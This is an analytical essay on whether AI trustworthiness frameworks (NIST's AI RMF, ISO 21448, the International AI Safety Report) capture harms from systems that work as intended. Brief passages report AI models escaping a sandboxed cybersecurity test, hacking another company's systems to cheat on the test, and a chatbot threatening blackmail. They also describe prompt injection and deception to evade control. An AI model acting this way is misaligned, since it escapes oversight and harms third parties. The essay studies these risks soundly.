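# AI harms from systems that work as intended, and whether trustworthiness frameworks can represent them

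## What trustworthiness frameworks ask of an AI system

An AI system can harm people by making a mistake, as when a hospital chatbot tells a nurse to give ten times the right dose of a drug. It can also harm people while working correctly. If a model works out how to break into the hospital's network for someone who plans to lock the patient records and demand a ransom, it may do more damage than the chatbot without making a mistake. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written many guidelines on what makes an AI system trustworthy, and the technical properties in them mostly concern mistakes. Whether the guidelines can also account for the break-in depends first on what they require.

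Many of these guidelines are property-based frameworks, which assess a system against a list of desirable characteristics, such as reliability, security and fairness. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016, and grouped their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and "non-maleficence", the duty to avoid doing harm, in 60. No principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often had different meanings in different documents. Jobin and colleagues filed safety, security, precaution and bodily integrity under non-maleficence. That principle sounds as if it should cover the break-in, but it is too broad for an engineer to work out what to test.

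The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set seven requirements in 2019: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles the same year, on inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

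The AI Risk Management Framework is a better source of exact definitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released it in January 2023. Congress asked for the framework in a 2020 law, and organisations use it voluntarily. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the first part describes the risks of AI and the characteristics of trustworthy systems. The second part gives organisations four tasks for dealing with those risks: govern, map, measure and manage.

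NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest. It leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another, since a more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest characteristic.

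### What the definitions measure

NIST took most of its technical definitions from international standards that cover products and systems in general. The hospital chatbot, with some invented figures, can illustrate these definitions.

Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, "that the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Someone first has to write down the requirement, such as the correct adult dose for every drug the hospital stocks, and then show that the chatbot meets it. Accuracy is the closeness of a result "to the true values or the values accepted as being true". If the right dose is 5 mg and the chatbot gives 50 mg, its answer is off by 45 mg. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a set time and under set conditions. A chatbot that answers 99% of dose questions correctly in January and 90% in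 June has a reliability problem. Robustness, which NIST also calls generalizability, is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". If the chatbot's score drops to 80% whenever nurses type in abbreviations, it is not robust.

Each definition compares what a system did with what it should have done, or with what it did under easier conditions. Accuracy, reliability and robustness are therefore failure-oriented properties, as is validity. They measure how far a system falls short of what someone requires of it. At best, a system does not fall short at all, and these definitions do not cover what it then makes possible.

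Under these definitions, the model that helped the intruder scores well if breaking into networks counts as its task, and has no score if nobody wrote a requirement about break-ins. Who decides a system's intended use is itself a hard question. Under robustness, NIST also asks that a system in an unexpected setting behave in ways that keep potential harm to people small. This goes beyond the borrowed definition by addressing harm, but NIST attaches no measure to it.

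Security and resilience look more promising for the break-in because they concern attackers. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events or changes in its environment or use, or "degrade safely and gracefully" when it cannot. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. The common threats that NIST lists are all attacks on the AI system: adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and the theft of models or training data. The hospital's network was not secure in this sense, but the model that helped the intruder may have been, since nobody stole it or tampered with it and the intruder may have had authorised access through a paid account. NIST briefly mentions misuse of a model under resilience but gives no definition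 or test there.

By contrast, "safe" is defined only by outcome, without reference to errors, requirements or levels of performance. AI systems should "not under defined conditions, lead to a state" of danger to human life, health, property or the environment. A model that helps someone shut down a hospital's records has led to a state of danger to health, however well it worked. On a plain reading, then, "safe" covers the break-in as well as the wrong dose.

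The plain reading has two weak points. First, the definition applies only "under defined conditions", and a hospital that defines those conditions as ordinary clinical use has left out the intruder. Second, much of the practical advice NIST gives under the definition is about malfunction. It recommends early planning to prevent failures or dangerous conditions, testing in the setting where the system will work, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". A model that correctly answers an intruder's questions about network software arguably shows no such deviation. NIST also relies on end users to make responsible decisions, which is reasonable to expect of a nurse but not of an extortionist. Whether the framework covers this kind of harm depends largely on whether one reads "safe" by its definition or by the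 advice that follows it.

The remaining four entries fit the failure-oriented description less well. Transparency concerns how much people can find out about a system and its outputs. Explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means for the user. Fairness includes equality and equity, and NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still make existing disparities worse. This can harm people who may never have used the system, even when its predictions are correct.

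In the privacy entry, NIST warns that AI systems can create new privacy risks by inferring who someone is or facts about them that used to be private. These inferences do more damage the more accurate they are, so the list has some room for harms that grow with performance. However, NIST defines the broad technical properties at the base of the list in terms of how systems fall short.

### Capability, propensity and dual use

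All of these definitions best fit a system that has one job. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) describes how quickly such systems stopped being the norm. On its timeline, AI before late 2022 meant predictive models that classified things or made recommendations, with a person to interpret each output. Then came chatbots, followed by assistants inside everyday software and, by 2024–25, agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. NIST released its framework about two months after ChatGPT appeared, so it must have written most of it before ChatGPT's release. One of Schlenoff's slides describes governance approaches designed for predictive AI as "brittle" in the new landscape. A slide is limited support for that claim, but Schlenoff heads the division for AI research, measurement and standards at NIST, the agency responsible for the framework.

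The newer systems run on general-purpose models, which can translate, write software, answer medical questions and do many other tasks without being built for each one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluator can write out what a dose chatbot should do and check whether it does it, but a frontier model can do far more things than anyone has written requirements for. Some of its abilities may surprise its developer.

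People who test frontier models separate capability from propensity. Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it to do so, and propensity is what it tends to do when people use it. A model with low propensity but high capability might refuse nearly every request for help with a break-in, yet still be able to plan one if a skilled person rephrases the request, splits it into innocent-looking pieces or retrains the model slightly. Developers limit harmful use with safeguards such as training a model to refuse, filtering its outputs or checking who holds an account. Refusal training mainly changes propensity and often leaves much of the capability in place. A successful capability test shows that the capability exists, but a failed one may only show that the tester did not try hard enough.

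Capability also differs from reliability, because a model that usually fails can still give an attacker a serious capability. Suppose a model produces a working method of intrusion in only 5% of attempts. It would score poorly on any measure of reliability. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 60. An intruder can keep trying if they can easily tell a working method from a broken one and the hospital does not notice them in the meantime. A nurse cannot keep trying drug doses in this way, so a 5% success rate would disqualify a model for that use.

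A dual-use capability serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Finding flaws in network software is a standard example, because a hospital's security staff need to find the same flaws as an attacker in order to fix them. In export control, "dual-use" has long referred to goods with both commercial and military applications, a narrower sense than the one now common in AI policy.

The best-known official definition is now history. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its size and breadth of use. The rest of the test was whether the model showed, or could easily come to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy or to public health and safety. The order gave three examples:

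- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

The last of these fits poorly under the label "dual-use", because it concerns what a model might do on its own and has no obvious beneficial side. The order also counted a model as dual-use even if the developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses, so the definition depended on capability rather than propensity.

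Its wording is the opposite of most of the NIST definitions. In January 2023 NIST described risk largely as inadequate performance, and in October another part of the US government described it as high performance. The two descriptions are compatible, since the wrong dose and the break-in are both real possibilities, but a measure designed for one kind of risk does not automatically detect the other.

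### Where the NIST revision stands

NIST is rewriting its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to a notice on the framework's home page. The only specific instructions on record are about what to remove. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to take out references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions could affect the entry on fairness, which mentions equity, but would not change the definitions of validity, reliability, accuracy, robustness, safety and security. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among the work still ahead. The copy in the agency's online resource center still had the notice in August. No revised text appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 1.0 is still current.

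NIST has since extended the framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or setting. It published a profile on generative AI in July 2024 and proposed one for critical infrastructure in April 2026. NIST's *Concept Note* for the infrastructure profile keeps the older approach. The profile is meant to help infrastructure operators tell developers what they require of a trustworthy system.

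Recent NIST documents also use "superintelligence", or SI, for the systems that NIST used to call artificial intelligence. President Trump ordered federal departments to make this change on September 29, 2026. The new term does not imply that the systems surpass human minds. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say AI. The framework has kept its old name, even on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

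NIST has a separate track for dual-use capability. According to its March slides, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses models for dual-use capabilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, and chairs a task force on such tests whose members include the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. A newer publication from this track is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from November 24 that is open for comment until February 22. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The draft is separate from the framework, as is NIST's report on a May 2026 workshop about AI incidents. The bulletin announcing the report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists misuse and malfunction as different sources of harm.

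## What it means for a system to work as intended

NIST defines validity and reliability in terms of an intended use or a requirement, which someone has to decide. Whether a system works as intended can therefore depend on whose intentions count. This hardly matters for the hospital chatbot, because the company that built it, the hospital, the nurses and the patients all want the correct dose. People agree much less about what a general-purpose model is for. If it writes working code for an intruder, it does what the intruder wanted, against the wishes of nearly everyone else.

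There are at least four candidates:

- The designer's specification is what the developers set out to build, such as a model that writes correct code.
- The provider's usage policy is what customers may do with the system. The provider can be the developer or a company selling a product built on another company's model.
- The user's request is what the person using the system asks it to do.
- The public's expectation is what people in general would accept. They include third parties, whom a system affects although they neither use nor provide it.

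The table applies these viewpoints to four invented cases. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get into a system, and an authorised tester is someone the hospital has asked to look for such flaws. The provider's policy in these cases bans break-ins but allows authorised testing.

| Case | Designer's specification | Provider's usage policy | User's request | Public's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
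| A chatbot gives a nurse the wrong drug dose | Not met | User follows it | Not met | Not met |
| A model gives an intruder a working exploit | Met, unless it includes refusing such requests | User breaks it | Met | Not met |
| A model gives an authorised tester the same exploit | Met | User follows it | Met | Met |
| Pricing software keeps prices high | Met | User follows it | Met | Not met, at least for buyers |

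A wrong dose is easy to call a failure because the designer, the user and the public all wanted a correct one. An exploit is harder to classify because an intruder and a tester can receive the same code, and the only difference is that the tester has the hospital's permission. An evaluator who sees only the code must give both answers the same score. Asking users whether they have permission would not reliably separate the two cases, because an intruder can lie.

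A specification can also contain aims that conflict. A developer may want a model to write working code and to refuse to help criminals. If the model writes a working exploit for an intruder, it satisfies the first aim and violates the second, so every misuse can be described as a failed safeguard. Pricing software, however, may not violate any aim of its designer, since the sellers who use it get the revenue they paid for.

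The public's expectation catches the most harms in the table, but it is the hardest viewpoint to test against because it is only partly recorded in law and no single document contains all of it. Buyers and sellers also want different things from pricing software. A specification leaves more out, but an engineer can check whether a system meets it.

### Why engineers separate reliability from safety

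Safety engineers faced a version of this problem long before general-purpose AI. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) argues that, contrary to a common assumption in engineering, accidents can happen even when no part of a system fails, because reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. During the descent, its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal for legs of that kind. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown, as required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not allowed for how they would interact.

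This result follows from how engineers define failure. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, and its requirements specify that function, so a component that meets a bad requirement has not failed. Leveson adds that there can be no failure where there are no stated or assumed requirements, which is roughly the case for much of what a frontier model can do.

The lander case still differs from the break-in because the crash served nobody's purpose and resulted from a mistake, although the mistake was in the design of the whole system rather than in any one part. Leveson's example of a chemical plant is closer to the break-in. The plant is reliable but unsafe, because it consistently makes its chemicals while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. Leveson distinguishes requirements, which come from an organisation's purpose, from constraints, which limit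 how it may pursue that purpose. For the plant, making chemicals is a requirement and not poisoning people nearby is a constraint. Designers usually write the requirements for an AI system, while many of the constraints come from the public.

Even the plant differs from the exploit, because its owners could, at least in principle, capture the toxic material and go on making the same chemicals. The exploit's harm can't be removed this way, since the working code itself harms the hospital.

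A nuclear bomb is a better comparison on this point. Leveson observes that not building the bomb is the surest protection against accidental detonation, and that the most effective alternatives also make it less likely to detonate when required. AI developers face a similar trade-off, because a measure that keeps exploits from intruders may also keep them from testers.

But Leveson is concerned here with accidents. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Since the intruder planned the hospital's loss but the hospital did not, her definition of safety also depends on whose viewpoint we take, at least when someone causes harm on purpose.

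### How a road-vehicle standard treats misuse and abuse

The title of a standard for carmakers, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448), seems to describe the break-in exactly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2022 to complement its older ISO 26262 series, which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is wrong.

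A car whose emergency braking system works as built may still hit a pedestrian if the camera cannot pick them out against a low sun. ISO calls this shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning that either the specification left something out or the system does not perform well enough for the situation. Possible causes listed by ISO include poor perception of the surroundings, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and unexpected behaviour by a decision-making algorithm. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

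Despite its title, the standard mostly concerns systems that are not good enough. It usefully widens the idea of failure beyond broken parts and deviations from a specification. But unlike a better camera, which makes the car safer, a better exploit makes the hospital less safe.

The ISO standard includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as when a driver stops paying attention while a partly automated car steers. This driver does not intend harm, whereas "misuse" in AI policy usually means deliberately using a system to cause harm.

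ISO excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. A late draft, listed in the Danish catalogue as DS's *Road vehicles*, gave the example of attaching a substitute hand to the steering wheel to defeat the check that the driver is holding it. A driver might do this just to use a phone, so feature abuse does not require malice.

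Suppose a driver deliberately steers a car into a crowd. The car has no faults or functional insufficiencies, and nobody has hacked it. ISO's overview of which standards cover which hazards lists another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for attacks on a vehicle's security, but none for feature abuse, so none of the listed standards covers the deliberate driver.

This exclusion is defensible for cars, because police and courts deal with people who use vehicles as weapons, and a carmaker can do little about them by improving its sensors. The same exclusion would work badly for a general-purpose model. Its intended use is so broad that few actions clearly violate it until a provider writes a usage policy, and deliberate harm is one of the main reasons governments worry about such models. An AI standard that copied ISO's scope would not cover the break-in. ISO is now revising the road-vehicle standard,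 and the working draft it was studying in July 2026 has the same exclusions.

### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk have often started by asking whether anyone meant to do harm, and by 2019 they commonly divided the risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user is malicious. They argue that this division misses harms that can occur without either.

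Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and to do so fully or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped start and widen the war. The trains ran as intended, and nobody had to misuse them. In an AI version of this worry, better data collection and processing let one country track another's missiles and submarines. The second country fears losing its ability to retaliate and feels pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if AI plays no part in the fighting.

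Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective because it concerns the incentives and surroundings in which people act. The risk of misuse might fall a great deal if a malicious user changed their mind, and the risk of an accident might fall if an engineer took more care. But a structural risk stays about the same when one person behaves differently, because everyone else still faces the same pressures.

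They propose this perspective as an addition to the other two, and more than one can apply to the same event. An Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. The car behaved as the engineers had configured it, but not as a pedestrian would expect. Calling the crash an accident is accurate, but it leaves out the pressures that made it more likely.

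In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) rejects the split between accident and misuse when discussing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He expects most of this risk to come from people who deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it while others bear much of the harm, as with climate change. In his view, calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves the people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that a villain wanted the disaster, though he thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

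Several researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, disagreed with him in the comments. John Wentworth said he associates industrial accidents with obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or company was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some way of distinguishing an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers tend to assume he means the makers wanted it, even after he repeatedly tells them otherwise.

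The replies seem stronger on the meaning of "accident". Byrnes mentions that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. But Krueger mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes came to agree with him on that. Byrnes's example was a war in which each side uses advanced AI to win and the fighting wipes out humanity. Each AI does what its generals want, and neither side has to be a "bad actor".

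The exchange also exposed an ambiguity in "intended". Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, proposed sorting disasters by whether the developers intended the bad result. Krueger asked whether that meant a result they sought or merely one they could predict. He later suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications. This fits the seller using pricing software, who wants more revenue and can predict that buyers will pay more, but may never have considered whether that is a harm. If a harm counted as intended only when someone wanted it for its own sake, very few would qualify, since even the intruder mostly wants the ransom.

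### The International AI Safety Report's categories

The most widely backed classification today has three parts. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, group the risks of general-purpose AI as follows:

- malicious use, which covers AI-generated content for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
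- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of human control over AI;
- systemic risks, which cover effects on the labour market and on people's autonomy.

They say the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The overlap is larger than it first appears, and much of it depends on whose intentions count. The glossary defines a malfunction as the "failure of a system to operate as intended by its developer or user". Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for exploits, and an intruder gets one anyway by rephrasing the request. The model has operated as the user intended but not as the developer intended. Read literally, the definition makes this both a malfunction and malicious use.

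Harms classed as malfunctions can also come from systems that work as intended. In their chapter on malfunctions, under loss of control, Bengio and colleagues include the possibility that someone designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control. A system that undermined control in this way would be working as that person intended.

Their glossary handles safety better, defining it as being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This plainly covers the intruder, whereas NIST's definition does so only on a generous reading of "defined conditions". But the glossary's definition does not mention systemic risks, so it is unclear whether a model that harms people through the labour market counts as unsafe.

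The glossary says that systemic risks arise from changes in behaviour, organisations or society "rather than directly from AI capabilities", but elsewhere in the report Bengio and colleagues trace them to the widespread deployment of highly capable AI. Capability still matters, though perhaps indirectly. A translator loses work to a model partly because the model translates well. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, so the term is easy to misread across documents. "Structural harm", meaning harm from changed incentives and institutions without any malfunction or malicious user, is a less ambiguous name for much the same thing.

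### A working definition of capability harm

Each of these schemes sorts harms by what went wrong or by who meant what. None asks directly whether the harm grows as the system gets better at its job. A definition that does can borrow from several of them:

A capability harm is one that an AI system helps cause by competently doing what its user asked, and that would have been smaller or less likely if the system had been worse at that task.

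The "user" is whoever sets the task, including a company that runs pricing software without typing any requests. The user's viewpoint determines whether the system worked, but harm to anyone affected counts. The definition applies whether or not the user follows the provider's policy, so it covers both the intruder, who breaks the policy, and the sellers, who follow theirs. Harm counts even if no one seeks or notices it.

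The wrong dose meets neither part of the definition, because the nurse asked for the right dose and a better chatbot would have given it. The intruder's exploit meets both. The tester's exploit involves the same capability but causes no harm, as long as the tester keeps it safe. The pricing software qualifies if a less effective version would have left prices lower.

A harm is not a capability harm just because someone intended it. In what Bengio and colleagues call prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database so that an AI agent reads them and acts against its user's wishes. This could make the hospital's chatbot give wrong doses. The nurse would not get what she asked for, and a more robust chatbot would have resisted the attack. NIST's existing definitions of robustness and security can describe such an attack reasonably well.

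The definition will sometimes be difficult to apply. An exploit might lock the hospital's records as the intruder planned but also, because of a bug, shut down equipment the intruder meant to leave alone. The locked records are a capability harm, but the shutdown is a mistake that happened while causing it.

The comparison with a worse system is also hypothetical. If the intruder could easily have found an equally good exploit elsewhere, a worse model would have changed little, and the harm would not count against the actual model. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what attackers could do without it. Nobody can observe this risk directly, but experiments that measure uplift can help estimate it.

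Capability harm should also be distinguished from misalignment, though critics of AI often discuss them together. A misaligned model pursues something that its operators, the people running or instructing it, did not intend. Bengio and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly, to mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. If society's intentions are the standard, a model that helps an intruder is misaligned by definition. The narrower sense is more useful here because it makes misalignment easier to tell apart from capability harm.

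An experiment they describe illustrates the narrower sense. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to navigate but had learned the wrong goal. In a more serious setting, an agent like this could do more damage if it were better at getting around obstacles. Harm from misalignment can therefore grow with capability too, which is why the definition of capability harm also requires that the system did what its user asked.

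An aligned model can be more dangerous than a misaligned one. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user, which nobody had intended. A chatbot that makes such threats but has no means of carrying them out is misaligned, but it can do only limited harm. A model that writes a working exploit for anyone who asks is doing what its users want, and it could do much more harm.

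The remedies differ as well. Training the agent with the coin in many different places might teach it the goal its trainers intended. Training the exploit-writing model to follow its users' intentions more closely would make it more useful to the intruder.

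## The argument that failure-based properties miss capability risk

A capability harm happens when a system does its task well, whereas accuracy, reliability and robustness measure how far a system falls short. This contrast leads to an argument against relying on such properties:

1. Reliability, accuracy and robustness measure how little a system falls short of the performance someone requires of it.
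2. Some serious harms need the system to perform well at a task.
3. So a better score on these properties does not lower those harms, and can raise them.
4. So a framework built from such properties alone cannot represent those harms.

A framework can mention a harm without measuring it. Here, a framework represents a harm if making a system more likely to cause that harm, all else equal, worsens at least one of the system's scores. An update that makes the hospital chatbot give more wrong doses lowers its accuracy, so a framework that scores accuracy represents that harm. But an update that makes a model write better exploits for intruders does not lower its accuracy or reliability, and may raise both.

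Research on AI risk already contains parts of this argument. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) distinguish competence-based hazards, where a system succeeds at something people don't want, from incompetence-based hazards, where it fails at something they do want. They think metrics such as accuracy and robustness readily capture some kinds of incompetence. Harmful competence is harder to assess because nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a system might do well.

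Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the same distinction and classifies AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a competence risk. Chin lists "create trustworthy AI" as the measure against incompetence and capability evaluations as the one against harmful competence. This way of sorting remedies doesn't prove that trustworthiness frameworks can't help reduce weapons risks.

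### A toy model of a ten-step project

This simplified example uses invented numbers. A general-purpose AI model does each step of a job correctly with probability *r*, its per-step reliability. An ordinary user who needs one step gets an error with probability 1 − *r*. An intruder's project takes ten steps and works only if all ten are right, so it succeeds with probability *r*¹⁰. The last two columns of the table relax some of the assumptions.

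| Per-step reliability | Errors for ordinary users | Project succeeds, basic version | Project succeeds, two tries per step | Project succeeds, all steps succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 11% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 60% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 90% | 99.9% | 99% |

In the basic version, raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.99 cuts ordinary errors to a twentieth and makes the intruder more than eight times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who looks only at errors sees a steady improvement. But this version assumes that the steps are independent, that the intruder gets no second attempts, and that all other barriers to the harm stay fixed.

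*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) provides some support for modelling long tasks in this way. Ord analysed data from METR, a research organisation that compares AI agents' success on tasks with the time people need for them. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained the results fairly well. On that model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. One explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task.

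In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether this is true, because the same rates could arise if each task had its own constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five frontier models in one release of METR's data, they suggest that the failure rate rises during at least part of a task, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In another release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human task times.

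The numbers in the table depend heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the model gets 99% of steps right in the half of projects that suit it, and 61% in the other half. Its average reliability is still 0.80, but about 46% of projects succeed instead of 11%. The last column shows the extreme case, in which a project's steps either all succeed or all fail.

In real results, successes and failures do cluster. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and had a 25% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight. That chance would have been about 2% if the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard. Clustering makes the intruder's gain from greater reliability much smaller but does not reverse it.

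Second attempts also shrink the gain from better reliability. If the intruder can tell when a step has gone wrong and retry it once, a model with a reliability of 0.80 gets each step right 96% of the time and the whole project succeeds 66% of the time, which leaves less room for improvement. Clustered failures limit this effect, because a model that has failed a step once is more likely to fail it again.

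Some attackers hardly need reliability. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that generic phishing, which sends the same fraudulent message to many people, makes money despite very low success rates. The steep rise in the basic version best fits projects in which a failed step is expensive or alerts the victim.

An attacker may also face barriers that a model can't remove. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the point where a harm becomes feasible to a gate. AI can add rungs such as code or troubleshooting, but it can't supply a trusted audience for propaganda or fissile material for a bomb. If the intruder in the toy model has only a 2% chance of overcoming the other barriers, the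 overall chance of success is 0.2%, 1.2% or 1.8% at the three levels of reliability. The proportional rise is the same as it would be without those barriers, but the absolute rise is small. If a barrier is impassable, there is no rise.

The barriers may also change, because the hospital's security staff can use the same model to find and fix flaws. If they gain more from it than the intruder does, the intruder's chances could fall as reliability rises.

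AI could also reduce the number of steps a project requires. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps and finds that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source when fewer steps are necessary. In the toy model, cutting the project from ten steps to five, each with a reliability of 0.80, triples the intruder's chance of success from 11% to 33%, but would not change a reliability score.

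Finally, the toy model uses the same *r* for ordinary and harmful work. Correlations between benchmarks give some evidence about whether the two improve together in real models.

### Properties defined by outcomes

The first premise holds for reliability, accuracy and robustness, but not for "safe", which NIST defines by outcome. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same division. It groups validity, reliability, robustness and truthfulness as performance requirements. It defines behavioural safety separately, as preventing unacceptable harm from a system's outputs or actions, so an exploit that works is a safety problem under that definition.

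However, a safety measure can still measure failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's safety by whether it broke preset constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how serious the violations were. An agent that carried out the intruder's project would get a perfect safety score unless one of the constraints prohibited what it did. Rabanser and colleagues say that they use "safety" in a narrow sense, for limiting the damage when failures occur, and that they don't evaluate adversarial attacks. This is reasonable for a study of reliability, but a reader who sees only "safety" in a table of scores could easily misread the term.

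Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that this confusion is widespread in AI. Drawing on Leveson's work, he criticises the International AI Safety Report for presenting methods that make a model's outputs more reliable as safety methods. In his view, safety is a property of the whole system around the model, and a well-designed system can be safe even when the model is unreliable. His example is AI weather prediction in aviation, where a bad forecast need not endanger anyone if the rest of the system is built to handle it.

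### Harm from help that does not work

Incorrect help from a model can also cause harm. A ransom scheme against a hospital may do more damage if the model writes faulty code, because the hospital might pay and still not recover its records. A novice who follows wrong instructions for making a poison could injure themselves or a neighbour. A better model would prevent both harms, so they are not capability harms.

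These cases show that misuse can exploit a system's limitations as well as its strengths, as Wisakanto and colleagues note. They don't refute the argument, which is only that some serious harms depend on a system performing well.

Harm can also result from error and skill together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Musheno, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The models would have failed a test of whether they stayed within their instructions. But they could do this much damage only because they were skilled enough at hacking to exploit a previously unknown flaw and move from one system to another. A less capable model might have tried to get the same information and never left the test environment.

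### When a better score lowers the harm

The claim that a better score can't lower capability harms is too strong, because the effect depends on what the score measures. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, measure the consistency of an agent's results by running each task several times. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails to write a working exploit scores a perfect 1, as does one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time scores 0.81, while one that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36, even though the second would be more useful to most intruders. Under NIST's definition, an agent that always fails is not reliable, because it does not "perform as required".

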